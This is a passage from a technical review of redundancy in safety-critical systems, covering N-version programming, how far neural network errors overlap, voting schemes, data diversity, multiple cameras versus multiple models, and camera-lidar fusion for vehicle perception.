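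*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports such a test on 20 other programs, with 921,000 simulated inputs. The test also rejected independence. NASA led the work, and both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were co-authors.

In another objection, one critic argued that a voter gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed. The same disagreement about what counts as failure applies to perception systems that withhold their output.

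Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

Redundancy is still useful. By Knight and Leveson's figures, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, about a seventeenth of the single-program rate. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. By their counts, when the first program in a randomly chosen pair fails, the second also fails 1.8 per cent of the time. This is about 26 times the usual rate but still low enough for the second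 program to be a real help.

Experiments with N-version programming were rare because they were expensive. People have begun running them again now that language models can write programs cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recounts.

### How much the errors of neural networks overlap

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained pairs of small networks and tested both networks in each pair on the same images. One task was to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, and the other was to sort small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection. For each pair they calculated the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always err on the same images.

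When both networks learned from the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Using a different architecture or a different method of drawing the random starting weights barely changed the correlation. However, the architectures differed by only one layer, so this was a weak test of what a very different design could do. Training the networks on sets with no images in common had a larger effect, reducing the correlation to 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs.

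However, accuracy also fell with separate training images, from 91.2 to 89.6 per cent on the letters and from 72.1 to 66.3 per cent on the photographs. The reason is unclear, because Gottschalk and colleagues state that every network trained on half the available data in both arrangements. The loss of accuracy cancels the benefit of the lower correlation. The published correlations and accuracies imply that both networks misread the same letter in about 6.5 per cent of cases, with or without shared training images. For the photographs, the rate of joint errors rises from about 23 to 26 per cent with separate training images. A lower correlation therefore does not prove that a pair is safer, and comparing designs also requires the rate of joint errors.

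Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group and almost exactly 1 in the most certain group, where if one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. This is a problem for voters that give more weight to confident outputs, because a confident error usually came with a second one. Some of these images may be mislabeled, in which case both networks were right but were scored as wrong.

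Another approach is to train the networks to make different errors. The group added a penalty whenever one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on the letters to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. An extreme penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but also cut average accuracy from 91 to about 72 per cent. When the group trained five networks together under a strong penalty, one recognised only 39 per cent of the letters. In one example, the weaker networks in such a set often made errors on the same letters.

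Only one experiment in the study gave the networks different inputs, and it used handwritten digits in the form of three-dimensional shapes. Five networks each learned from flat projections taken at a different angle, and in the test each saw the same digit from its own angle. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. Much of the difference may come from the separate views, but the tasks also differed, and the networks were only 70 to 82 per cent accurate on the digits. A controlled test would compare the networks' errors when they all see the same projection of each digit with their errors when they see separate ones.

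In their study of damaged and restarted networks, Wen and colleagues compared three architectures that differ much more: the small LeNet, AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet50. All three were trained on photographs of German traffic signs and tested on 12,630 others. AlexNet misread 4.0 per cent of the test photographs, LeNet 7.0 per cent and ResNet50 7.9 per cent, an average of 6.3 per cent. The mean intersection of errors, α, was 0.37, whereas independent errors would have given about 0.05.

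This α is not directly comparable with Machida's, because Wen and colleagues divide by the size of the larger error set and Machida divides by the size of the smaller. If all three pairs overlap to the same degree, an α of 0.37 corresponds to about 0.60 by Machida's definition. Wen and colleagues multiply 0.37 by the average error rate and predict a joint error rate of 2.3 per cent for a pair. Their definition requires multiplying by the error rate of the worse network in each pair, which gives about 2.8 per cent.

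The table converts the results of all these tests into one measure, the probability that a second version is wrong when the first is wrong. If errors were independent, the two columns of figures would be equal.

| Versions and input | Error rate of one version | Second also errs when the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Separately written programs, same data (Knight and Leveson) | 0.07% | 2% |
| Letters, same image, same training data (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 9% | 74% |
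| Letters, same image, separate training data | 10% | 62% |
| Photographs, same image, same training data | 28% | 81% |
| Photographs, same image, separate training data | 34% | 77% |
| German traffic signs, same image, three architectures (Wen and colleagues) | 6% | about 45% |
| Digits, a separate view for each network (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 25% | 43% |

In the missile experiment, a second program would have caught nearly all of the first program's failures, whereas a second network trained on the same letters as the first catches only about a quarter of the first network's errors. The traffic-sign networks do better than the letter networks, perhaps because their architectures differ more, but the tasks differ too much to separate that cause from others.

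These tests also do not show whether more accurate networks make more similar errors. In the letter experiment, the more accurate pairs had more correlated errors, but they were also the pairs that shared training data. By contrast, in one example with five networks under the strong penalty, the network that performed well made errors comparatively unlike those of the others. All the networks in the table are also small or old by current standards, so the percentages are better evidence that errors on a shared image overlap heavily than of how much the errors of two modern detectors would overlap.

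### What voting gains

Voting corrects few errors when the networks' errors overlap this much. The five networks of Gottschalk and colleagues were given identical letters. Each read 91 per cent of them correctly, and at least three networks were right on 92 per cent. Five networks with the same accuracy but independent errors would produce a correct majority on more than 99 per cent. All five networks misread 4 per cent of the letters, so no voter could have recovered those.

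The five networks with separate views of the digits gained more. They were right in 75 per cent of cases on average, and a majority of the five was right in 82 per cent, about halfway to the 90 per cent expected if their errors were independent. They were still less accurate than the networks reading letters, because their task was harder or their training data was poorer.

Gao and colleagues tested voting on the German traffic signs with AlexNet and two stronger networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same images. On about 6,300 test images, the best network, EfficientNetB0, was right 98.1 per cent of the time and a majority vote 97.9 per cent. AlexNet and VGG16 outvoted correct answers from EfficientNetB0 slightly more often than they corrected its mistakes. Weighted soft voting, which gives more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes, reached 98.4 per cent.

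The gain over EfficientNetB0 alone is about 17 images. The more useful result is that weighted soft voting made 11 errors that could lead to a serious accident, while EfficientNetB0 and the majority vote each made 17. These numbers are small, but the group rightly set the weights on one half of the original test set and measured the results on the other.

Railway tests add the task of outlining an area instead of naming an object. Jaß and Thomas (2025), in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, trained three different networks to mark the track ahead of a train, so that other software can look for obstacles there. Each network receives the same camera image and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the track. The dataset contained 15,519 images, including 2,328 for testing. Two of the networks produced outlines that overlapped the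 true track by about 95 per cent on average, and the third, a much smaller network, did slightly worse.

The researchers compared two ways of combining the three networks' outlines. The first uses the whole outline from the most confident network. It picked the best outline in 56.9 per cent of the test images, the second best in about a third and the worst in just over a tenth. A random choice would pick the best a third of the time, so confidence helps identify the best outline, but this method can never produce an outline better than the best of the three. The second takes a majority vote on each pixel, so it can combine the good parts of different outlines. It produced slightly more outlines with an overlap above 98 per cent than the first method did.

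Jaß and Thomas also used the agreement between the networks as a warning signal. Their system multiplies the confidence of the combined outline by the average overlap between the three individual ones. If the result is too low, the train can slow down or stop. Making this check stricter raised the average quality of the outlines that passed, but only slightly. One reason may be that most outlines were already good. Another is that no such check can detect an error when all three networks place the track in the same wrong position, because their outlines still overlap.

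The test was also fairly easy. All the test images came from videos of a single Norwegian line that also supplied much of the training material. The researchers chose the system's thresholds on the same 2,328 images they used to evaluate it, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images. The test did not measure how the three networks would perform together on an unfamiliar line.

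### Altered images that fool several networks

An attacker can also make hard images deliberately. Small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can produce an adversarial image that leads a network to misread a sign. When all versions share an input, one such image reaches all of them.

Gao and colleagues altered the test images with a weak method and a strong one. Under the weak method, each network stayed above 92 per cent accuracy on the German signs, and all the voting rules stayed above 97 per cent. Under the strong method, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 47 per cent, EfficientNetB0's to 55 per cent and VGG16's to 57 per cent. The voting rules scored 61 to 62 per cent.

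The researchers present this as a large improvement, but they compare it with AlexNet, the weakest network. The gain over the best single network is about 5 percentage points rather than 15. The altered images also sometimes fooled several networks together. The majority vote, which can be wrong only if at least two of the three networks are, was wrong on 38 per cent of the altered images and 2 per cent of the unaltered ones.

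The voting rule affected dangerous errors more than accuracy. Under the strong attack, EfficientNetB0 made 118 errors that could cause a serious accident, compared with 338 for the majority vote and 48 for weighted soft voting. The majority vote probably did poorly because it uses AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagree, and AlexNet alone made 539 dangerous errors. Weighted soft voting gives AlexNet the least influence.

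A second collection of traffic signs gave similar but milder results. With the largest changes to the pixels, EfficientNetB0 alone was 92.2 per cent accurate. Adding two weaker networks and taking a majority vote lowered accuracy to 90.6 per cent, while weighted soft voting raised it to 92.8 per cent.

It is unclear how well these figures predict the effect of a deliberate attack on the whole system, because Gao and colleagues do not specify which of the networks the altered images were aimed at. Changes designed to fool one network may work less well on the others. An attacker who knows all three can look for changes that fool all of them, and would probably do more damage than the tests show.

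### Damaged networks

Redundancy has a clearer advantage when a fault affects one version alone. Wen and colleagues damaged their three traffic-sign networks by changing a randomly chosen weight in each, to imitate a memory fault or an attack on the software. Accuracy fell from 92–96 per cent to 75–77 per cent. They then calculated how reliable a system would be if its networks were occasionally damaged, later stopped working, and recovered after a restart.

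In this calculation, a network stays intact for about 25 minutes on average, and the system restarts one of its networks every five minutes as a precaution. With these restarts, reliability was 0.920 for a single network, 0.967 for two and 0.953 for three. Without them, it was 0.848, 0.944 and 0.903. The group calculated all these figures from measured error rates, not from actual votes on images.

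Two networks do better than three because of the decision rule. In the two-network system, the voter withholds its output when the networks disagree, and the calculation counts this as a success. In the three-network system, two wrong networks can outvote the correct one.

The advantage of two networks is probably larger than published, because an error in the paper inflates the results for the three-version system. The paper gives a reliability of 0.989 for three intact networks and 0.977 for two, but the first figure contains the extra factor described in the previous section. Without it, the reliability of three intact networks is 0.947. The same error makes three damaged networks appear more reliable, at 0.927, than one intact and two damaged networks, at 0.816. The corrected figure for three damaged networks is 0.799.

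Whether withholding an output counts as a success depends on what the vehicle does next. Wen and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a car that followed another vehicle along a short single-lane route. The versions were the small, medium and large sizes of one object detector, YOLOv5. They damaged some versions by randomly changing their weights, and the damage lasted for the whole run. The car drove the route ten times with each combination of intact and damaged versions, and each run lasted about 620 to 700 frames.

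| Networks in the car | Runs with a collision, out of 10 | Average frame of the first collision |
|---|---|---|
| One, intact | 0 | none |
| One, damaged | 9 | 89 to 119 |
| Two, both intact | 0 | none |
| Two, one of them damaged | 6 or 7 | 64 to 66 |
| Two, both damaged | 9 | 64 |
| Three, all intact | 0 | none |
| Three, one of them damaged | 0 | none |
| Three, two of them damaged | 5 or 7 | 272 to 335 |
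| Three, all damaged | 8 | 187 |

Where the table gives a range or two values, the group tested more than one combination of model sizes. At each of the three sizes, a damaged model used alone led to a collision in nine runs out of ten.

In the pair with one damaged network, the other network still detected the vehicle ahead, but the car hit that vehicle in 6 or 7 runs out of 10. The crashes happened partly because the voter gave no output when the networks disagreed, so the car kept its previous speed and acceleration. The reliability calculation had counted these disagreements as successes. The car also started close behind the other vehicle and had little time to avoid it. On average, the first collision came earlier than with a damaged network working alone.

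A pair could have done better with another response to disagreement, such as braking gently or keeping any object that either network detects. The result therefore counts against combining two versions with a voter that gives no output when they disagree, but it does not show that two versions are always too few. It also shows why it is hard to judge a perception system's reliability without the software that acts on its output.

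With three networks, two intact ones can outvote a damaged one, and the car completed all the runs safely. Ten runs without a collision don't rule out a true collision rate of up to about a quarter. The result is more convincing because two different combinations passed, but all the runs used the same route. When two of the three networks were damaged, the car collided in 5 or 7 runs. These collisions came much later than when a damaged network drove alone, which might give a driver or a backup system time to react.

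The simulation does not show how well the design handles the overlapping errors measured on letters and traffic signs. A single intact network never caused a collision on this route, so intact networks made no dangerous errors for a second or third version to correct. The three versions were also different sizes of the same detector, YOLOv5, so all three might fail on the same type of vehicle. Wen and colleagues damaged each network separately, and a majority vote handles separate faults best.

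They also assumed that the sensors always supply correct data. The runs are therefore evidence that three versions can tolerate a fault in one model, but not that they can tolerate a bad camera, which would have sent its images to all three networks at once.

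## Tests that give each model a different image

A designer can give one network a second image of the same scene instead of adding a second network, hoping that an error on one image will not recur on the other. Software engineers tried this idea on ordinary programs in the 1980s, long before anyone applied it to cameras.

### Data diversity

John Knight, one of the two researchers behind the missile experiment, developed the idea with Paul Ammann, and they called it data diversity. *Data Diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1986) notes that faulty programs often fail only in special cases, and that some programs can receive the same input in many logically equivalent forms. For example, a missile-tracking program might receive its radar echoes in a coordinate system rotated by one degree. The correct decision stays the same, but the program calculates with different numbers, so a rounding error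 that spoiled the original calculation may disappear.

Ammann and Knight (1988) describe two designs that run the same program on different forms of an input. A retry block runs the program once and checks the result. If the result fails the check, the block rewrites the input in another form and runs the program again. N-copy programming runs several copies of the program, each on a different form of the input, and a voter selects the output. The design Machida calls SMDI applies N-copy programming to perception by running one network on several images.

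Both designs depend on the size of the failure region, the set of neighbouring inputs on which a program fails. A slight change moves the input out of a small region but not a large one. This would explain why the chance of a second failure in the missile programs varied so much from fault to fault.

Data diversity can also reveal errors when the right answer is unknown, as is normal on the road. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) planted faults in commercial programs and looked for unexpected differences between outputs on related inputs. They concluded that the method can detect errors effectively.

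Images are harder to rewrite than coordinates because an image rarely has an exactly equivalent form. Shifting an image cuts off one edge, rotating it blends neighbouring pixels, and adding noise hides fine detail. Some changes also alter the meaning, such as rotating a 6 until it becomes a 9. In object detection, the system must also undo the change in the predicted boxes, since shifting the image moves every box by the same amount.

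### Altered copies and second cameras

If a network misidentifies a sign in a clear image because of an accidental pattern of pixels, shifting the image slightly may disrupt the pattern and correct the error. But altering the image cannot recover details hidden by dirt on the lens.

A second camera has its own lens and can see slightly further round obstacles. If a van is 5 metres ahead and a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, a camera mounted 0.6 metres to one side of the first camera sees an extra strip 0.6 metres wide at the pedestrian's distance, which is about enough to reveal one person.

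Detections from two cameras are harder to compare than detections from two copies of one image. If a copy is shifted or rotated, the new position of a bounding box can be calculated exactly, but the difference in its position between two cameras depends on how far away the object is. The detections may also differ when both are correct, because a van can hide a pedestrian from only one of the cameras.

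Two cameras both need light and lose contrast in fog. Plant protection systems sometimes use inputs that differ much more. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, use the term functional diversity for two channels that measure different physical quantities and can each shut down the plant. They warn that even these channels may have something in common in their implementation.

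### Altered digits and traffic signs

Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), tested altered copies of 10,000 handwritten digits and about 2,500 photographs of Belgian traffic signs. Machida gave one network each original image and three altered copies: one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated by 20 degrees, and one with random noise added. Machida also gave the original images to two other networks, one without convolutional layers (which detect local patterns) and one with more layers than the first.

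These tests allow a direct comparison between adding a second image and adding a second model. On the original images, the network misread 1.1 per cent of the digits and 5.2 per cent of the signs. The table, calculated from the published results, shows what happens when the network's answer is paired with a second answer.

| Second answer comes from | Digits: both wrong | Digits: only one wrong | Signs: both wrong | Signs: only one wrong |
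|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, shifted image | 0.70% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 20.5% |
| Same network, rotated image | 0.76% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| Same network, noisy image | 0.93% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Network without convolutional layers, same image | 0.56% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Larger network, same image | 0.46% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Most errors recurred on the altered copies. The network misread 109 digits, and it misread 70 of them again after the shift, 76 after the rotation and 93 with noise. The conjunction of errors, β, was therefore between 0.64 and 0.85 for the digits. For the signs it was between 0.78 and 0.98, far above the 0.4 in Machida's theoretical example. Adding noise to the signs corrected only 3 of 130 errors.

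Shifting and rotating the image corrected more errors but caused many new ones. The network classified only one of the two images correctly for about a fifth of the signs, and in nearly all of these cases it was the original. A system that withholds its output whenever the answers differ would give no output for about a fifth of the signs, but the share of signs misclassified in both images would be about one percentage point below the error rate for the original alone.

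On the digits, a second network did better than shifting or rotating the image. On the signs, it reduced joint errors by about as much, with far fewer disagreements. Training the first network on shifted and rotated images would probably reduce its disagreements between copies, but it might also make its answers on the copies more alike, including the wrong ones.

The results for stop signs show that an average can mislead. The network misread 3 of the 45 stop signs in the test, and it misread the same 3 in all the altered copies. The copies also introduced so many other errors that the network read only 13 of the 45 signs correctly every time. The network without convolutional layers read all 45 correctly, although it made almost twice as many errors as the first network on the whole set of signs. The numbers are small, but the second network helped with stop signs, while the altered copies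 did not.

A majority vote may not choose the right answer even when one version gives it. Machida shows that a vote among three versions beats the best single version only if the errors that version makes alone outnumber the errors that only the other two share. When Machida combined the first network with two older kinds of classifier on the digits, the vote would have corrected 20 errors and introduced 104. Those models read the same image, but the condition applies equally to copies. Rotated copies led to more than six times as many errors as the originals, so they seem poorly suited to a vote.

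The choice of alteration matters because rotation and noise, though equally simple, had very different effects on the signs. Takahashi, Machida and Wen (2022) studied this choice for systems with three versions. According to a summary by Wakigami and colleagues, their approach uses the neuron coverage improvement rate to search for combinations of altered images that make a system more reliable. Neuron coverage usually means the share of a network's units that a set of inputs activates, so the measure presumably favours copies that the network processes differently from the original.

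### The cost of a second image

Processing a second image requires either more time or a second processor. Wakigami and colleagues measured both requirements using small single-board computers and handwritten digits. One computer sent out each digit and a copy shifted up by one pixel. In one arrangement, a single computer ran the network on both images in turn. In the other, two computers with identical networks processed one image each. Another computer compared the answers and passed them on only if they matched.

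The network needed about 0.036 seconds per image. When images arrived every 0.1 seconds, the average response time was 0.04 seconds for a system with a single image, 0.09 seconds with two images on one computer, and 0.31 seconds with two images on two computers. When images arrived at random intervals, these times rose to 0.06, 0.12 and 1.77 seconds respectively.

The two-computer arrangement was slower because each computer had to wait for the other to finish its half of a pair. If one stream got ahead, its images queued up. The single computer avoided the queue by discarding that stream's surplus images, which left about a third of the pairs uncompared when images arrived at random, but almost none when they arrived regularly.

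Vehicle cameras normally run at a fixed frame rate, so the regular case is more relevant. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 0.6 metres in 0.04 seconds, 1.3 metres in 0.09 seconds and 4 metres in 0.31 seconds. Better synchronisation might remove much of the difference, since the delay came mostly from waiting. The set-up with two computers for the network also used more power, about 12 watts in total compared with 9 watts for the set-up with one.

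Between 99.5 and 99.9 per cent of the answers the system gave were right, compared with 96.8 per cent for a single image. These reliability figures leave out the answers the system withheld, so a car maker cannot use them to work out how often it would give no answer.

The improvement is also surprisingly large. The published figures imply that at most 15 per cent of the errors recurred as the same wrong digit after a one-pixel shift. In Machida's experiment, 64 per cent of the errors recurred after a two-pixel shift, although a larger shift should change more answers. Machida's figure includes cases in which the two wrong answers differed, and the two experiments used different networks, but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The one-pixel experiment is more useful for its timings than for its estimate of reliability.

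### Five cameras against five models

In 2026, Nagao and Machida used the driving simulator CARLA to test what a second camera would contribute on a road, which tests with altered digits cannot show. They mounted five cameras at the front of a simulated car, one in the centre and two on each side, 0.3 and 0.6 metres from the centre. Each camera recorded 2,000 images in one simulated town, and a small detector called YOLOv8n searched all of them for objects.

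The other design used only the centre camera and combined YOLOv8n with four detectors of other types (RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD). In both designs, Nagao and Machida started with YOLOv8n on the centre camera and added one version at a time.

Nagao and Machida also needed a way to score the designs that did not depend on a particular voter. They count objects rather than whole images, because older measures treat an image as covered only if at least one version makes no error on it. The two detectors in the earlier example of a person, a bicycle and a dog would score zero on those measures, since both miss the dog.

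For each image, they make a list O of every real object and every false alarm from any version. A version errs on an item in the list if it misses a real object or raises that false alarm. The two measures are then

coverage = 1 − average of (items that all versions get wrong / items in O)

certainty = 1 − average of (items that at least one version gets wrong / items in O)

The average includes all images, and an image with an empty list counts as error-free. Coverage is again the most that any voter can achieve, and certainty is the least. With a single version, the two measures are equal.

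| Versions | Cameras: coverage | Cameras: certainty | Models: coverage | Models: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Adding one model raised coverage as much as adding four cameras. The results were less one-sided on the older measure, the share of images in which at least one version made no error. That share was 71.3 per cent with two cameras and 71.0 per cent with two models, but 74.2 per cent with five cameras and 77.1 per cent with five models.

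Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs from a pool of seven models, including two more members of the YOLO family. Pairs within that family had coverage of about 0.85, while the best pair, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.93.

Coverage and certainty together also give the share of the first version's errors that the second repeats, the measure used above for letters and traffic signs. That share is about three quarters for a pair of YOLO models, 52 per cent for YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, and 36 per cent for FCOS and SSD. It is 80 per cent when YOLOv8n runs on images from both the centre camera and its neighbour.

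Nagao and Machida conclude that models with different architectures complement each other best, and their results broadly support this. But different architectures alone do not guarantee different errors. SSD has a different architecture from the YOLO models, yet its pairs with them had coverage of only 0.84 to 0.86, while every pair that included FCOS had coverage above 0.91. The difference may come from FCOS itself or from how its developers trained it.

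Their advice on choosing a third model has similar limits. They recommend the model with the lowest certainty when paired with each existing model, because it behaves least like them. For the pair of FCOS and SSD, this rule correctly picks RT-DETR, which raises coverage from 0.929 to 0.947. But it gets the order of the other candidates wrong. YOLOv5n has lower certainty with both existing models than RetinaNet or YOLOv11n does, yet it adds less coverage than either. Low certainty can mean that a model makes different errors or that it makes more errors.

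### What a voter can recover

Coverage is only an upper limit, and simple voters improved detection slightly at best. Nagao and Machida measured the results by mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. The best of the 21 pairs scored 0.591, and the best of the 35 groups of three scored 0.593. Four models with the consensus rule, which keeps an object if at least half the models find it, reached 0.609. Adding SSD, the weakest detector, as a fifth lowered the score to 0.559.

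Part of the reason is how coverage counts false alarms. If only one version reports a pedestrian who is not there, the others are right about that item, so it counts as covered. To reach the upper limit, a voter would have to discard every lone false alarm and keep every lone correct detection, but it cannot distinguish between them.

False alarms can even raise coverage. Suppose an image contains three objects and two versions miss the same one, so coverage for that image is two thirds. If one version adds three false alarms that the other does not, the list grows from three items to six, and both versions are wrong on only one of them. Coverage rises to five sixths and certainty falls from two thirds to one third, although neither version has found another object. Nagao and Machida describe high coverage with fairly low certainty as the ideal, but in this example false alarms alone produce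 that pattern.

Coverage still gives some indication of how well a combination will perform. Among the 35 groups of three models, its correlation with the final score was 0.72 when the voter kept every object that any model found, and 0.41 when the voter required all three to agree.

### Why the comparison favours the models

Nagao and Machida scored all five cameras against the positions of objects in the centre camera's image, which put the other four at a disadvantage. YOLOv8n scored 0.522 on the centre camera, 0.39 on the two cameras next to it and between 0.21 and 0.24 on the outermost two. The researchers attribute the fall to objects that are displaced or partly hidden in the side views. But moving a camera by 0.6 metres seems unlikely to make a detector less than half as good, so the scoring method may explain part of the fall.

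Simple geometry suggests that much of the fall comes from the scoring. If all the cameras point straight ahead, moving one sideways by 0.3 metres displaces an object's box by the equivalent of 0.3 metres at the object's distance. The displacement relative to the size of the box is therefore the same for near and distant objects. Two boxes of width W, displaced by a distance b, overlap by

overlap = (W − b) / (W + b)

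A detection counted as correct if its overlap with the label was at least 0.5, so even a perfect detection counts only if the object is at least three times as wide as the camera's distance from the centre. A pedestrian about half a metre wide has an overlap of only 0.25 on a camera 0.3 metres from the centre, so a perfect detection would count as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. Even a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, would only just reach the threshold on the outermost cameras.

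This calculation applies unless the researchers moved the boxes back before scoring them, and their paper describes no such step. It would also explain why voting lowered the score, because a voter treats the boxes around one pedestrian as two people if they overlap too little. With two cameras, the score fell from 0.522 to 0.436 when the voter kept every detection and to 0.332 when it required agreement. A real vehicle would convert the boxes into positions on the road before comparing them.

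The displacement could raise or lower coverage. If the side camera finds a pedestrian whom the centre camera missed, the scoring may count the pedestrian as missed by both. But the displaced box also counts as a false alarm that the centre camera avoided, which raises coverage. The published totals do not show which effect is larger, so the gap between 0.845 for two cameras and 0.904 for two models is not a reliable measure of their relative value.

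The scoring also leaves out the main advantage of another viewpoint. An object that only a side camera can see is missing from the reference list, so finding it counts as a false alarm. The outermost cameras were also at most 1.2 metres apart, and cameras further apart would see more behind parked vehicles.

Every lens was clean and every frame arrived during the test, so it did not measure the benefit of having other cameras when one fails. If one lens had been dirty, five models sharing that camera would have had no good image, whereas four of five separate cameras would still have had a clear view. The comparison measures how well each design corrects errors on intact images. On that measure, the evidence favors the five models over the five cameras, which agrees with Machida's results on digits.

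Nagao and Machida did not test different models on different cameras, the combination that Machida's theory ranks highest in ordinary cases. Such a test would need a fairer way of matching detections. The simulator tracks which pedestrian or car appears where in each image, so researchers could use separate reference positions for each camera and credit any version that finds a given pedestrian. They could then compare one model on two cameras, two models on one camera and two models on two cameras, first with all lenses clean and then with one covered.

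## Combining sensors before the neural network

Extra cameras still need light and a clear view, so many vehicles add lidar, which emits its own light. They combine data from the two sensors before identifying what is on the road. This can reveal objects that either sensor alone would miss, but it adds processing steps that every later model depends on.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw sensor data before a neural network processes it. For a camera and a lidar, software calculates which pixel each lidar point falls on. It uses the calibration, which records the sensors' relative position and orientation. The network then receives an image in which some pixels also have a measured distance.

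Late fusion runs the camera images and lidar points through separate networks, then combines their detections. *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the usual way of matching these detections. The software projects each lidar box into the image, and if it overlaps enough with a camera box, treats the two as the same object.

Intermediate fusion combines features, the numbers that a network calculates on the way from raw data to detections. Many current detectors do this on a grid of the ground around the car, seen from above (a bird's-eye view, or BEV). *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) studies several of these detectors, including a version of BEVFusion from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

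In BEVFusion, one network turns the camera images into features. Because a photograph contains no distances, the network also estimates how far away the scene is at each pixel. The system uses these estimates and the camera's calibration to place each feature at a point in three-dimensional space, then assigns it to the grid cell below that point.

Another network groups the lidar points into small boxes of space, calculates features for them and flattens the result onto the same grid. Each cell has two lists of numbers, one from each sensor. The system joins the lists, and further layers turn the combined grid into labelled boxes with positions and sizes.

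### Alignment in space and time

The two lists in a cell are useful together only if they describe the same patch of road. If the camera points one degree away from its calibrated direction, the features of an object 50 metres away land 0.9 metres to the side of the object's lidar points. The gap is 1.7 metres at two degrees and 4.4 metres at five. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector against calibration errors using these three angles, together with small shifts in position.

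Timing errors have a similar effect on moving objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* comes with software that delays a camera or lidar by one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. A car crossing a junction at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres during the shortest delay and 11 metres during the longest. A parked car stays in the right cell if the system corrects for its own vehicle's motion, so a timing fault may go unnoticed on a quiet street.

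Early fusion needs the sensor data to be aligned pixel by pixel. Late fusion tolerates more misalignment with large objects, because two boxes around a lorry still overlap if one is a metre off, while two boxes around a pedestrian may not.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one grid cell in a hundred near a crossing contains a pedestrian. In one cell, the image shows a blurred shape that is 20 times as likely to appear if someone is there. This evidence alone raises the probability of a pedestrian from 1 to 17 per cent. A few lidar points in the same cell, also 20 times as likely if someone is there, would do the same on their own. If the two sensors err independently, together they raise the probability to 80 per cent.

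A system that reports anything above 50 per cent finds this pedestrian only if it combines the camera and lidar evidence before deciding, because each network would discard the pedestrian on its own. Late fusion can avoid some of this loss by passing on uncertain detections. But if a calibration error moves the lidar evidence into the next cell, the combined grid contains two cells at 17 per cent and the system misses the pedestrian.

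Zhang and colleagues measured both the gain and its limits. They tested detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras and a lidar, and simulated bad weather at five levels of severity. The table gives mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the harshest level of each condition except snow, where every detector scored below 3 at that level.

| Simulated condition | DETR3D, cameras only | CenterPoint, lidar only | BEVFusion, both |
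|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Sunlight | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow, second-harshest level | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |

The detectors differ in design as well as in sensors, so the gaps between columns show only roughly how much fusion helps. But in fog, the fused detector does far better than either of the others. At night, the camera-only detector finds almost nothing, yet the dark images still seem to help BEVFusion, which scores 62.1 with them and 56.2 with the cameras switched off. Part of that difference may arise because the network was never trained on blank images.

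In heavy snow, the fused detector does worse than the lidar-only one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same recurring failure in the related task of labelling objects and surfaces in a three-dimensional scene, where fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using a single sound sensor. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 points.

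### What every later model shares

How much several networks share depends on where they branch off in the fusion process. If each network receives the same package of images and lidar points and does its own fusion, the networks share the sensors, the calibration and the clock. If they all take one finished grid as input, they differ only in their last layers and also share the two networks that filled the grid, along with any gaps in those two networks' training data.

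In either arrangement, extra versions protect only against errors in the models after the branching point. Suppose the fused data are bad enough to mislead every version in one frame in a thousand. Suppose also that on all other frames, each version errs one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Assuming independence is generous, given how much networks' errors overlap in tests.

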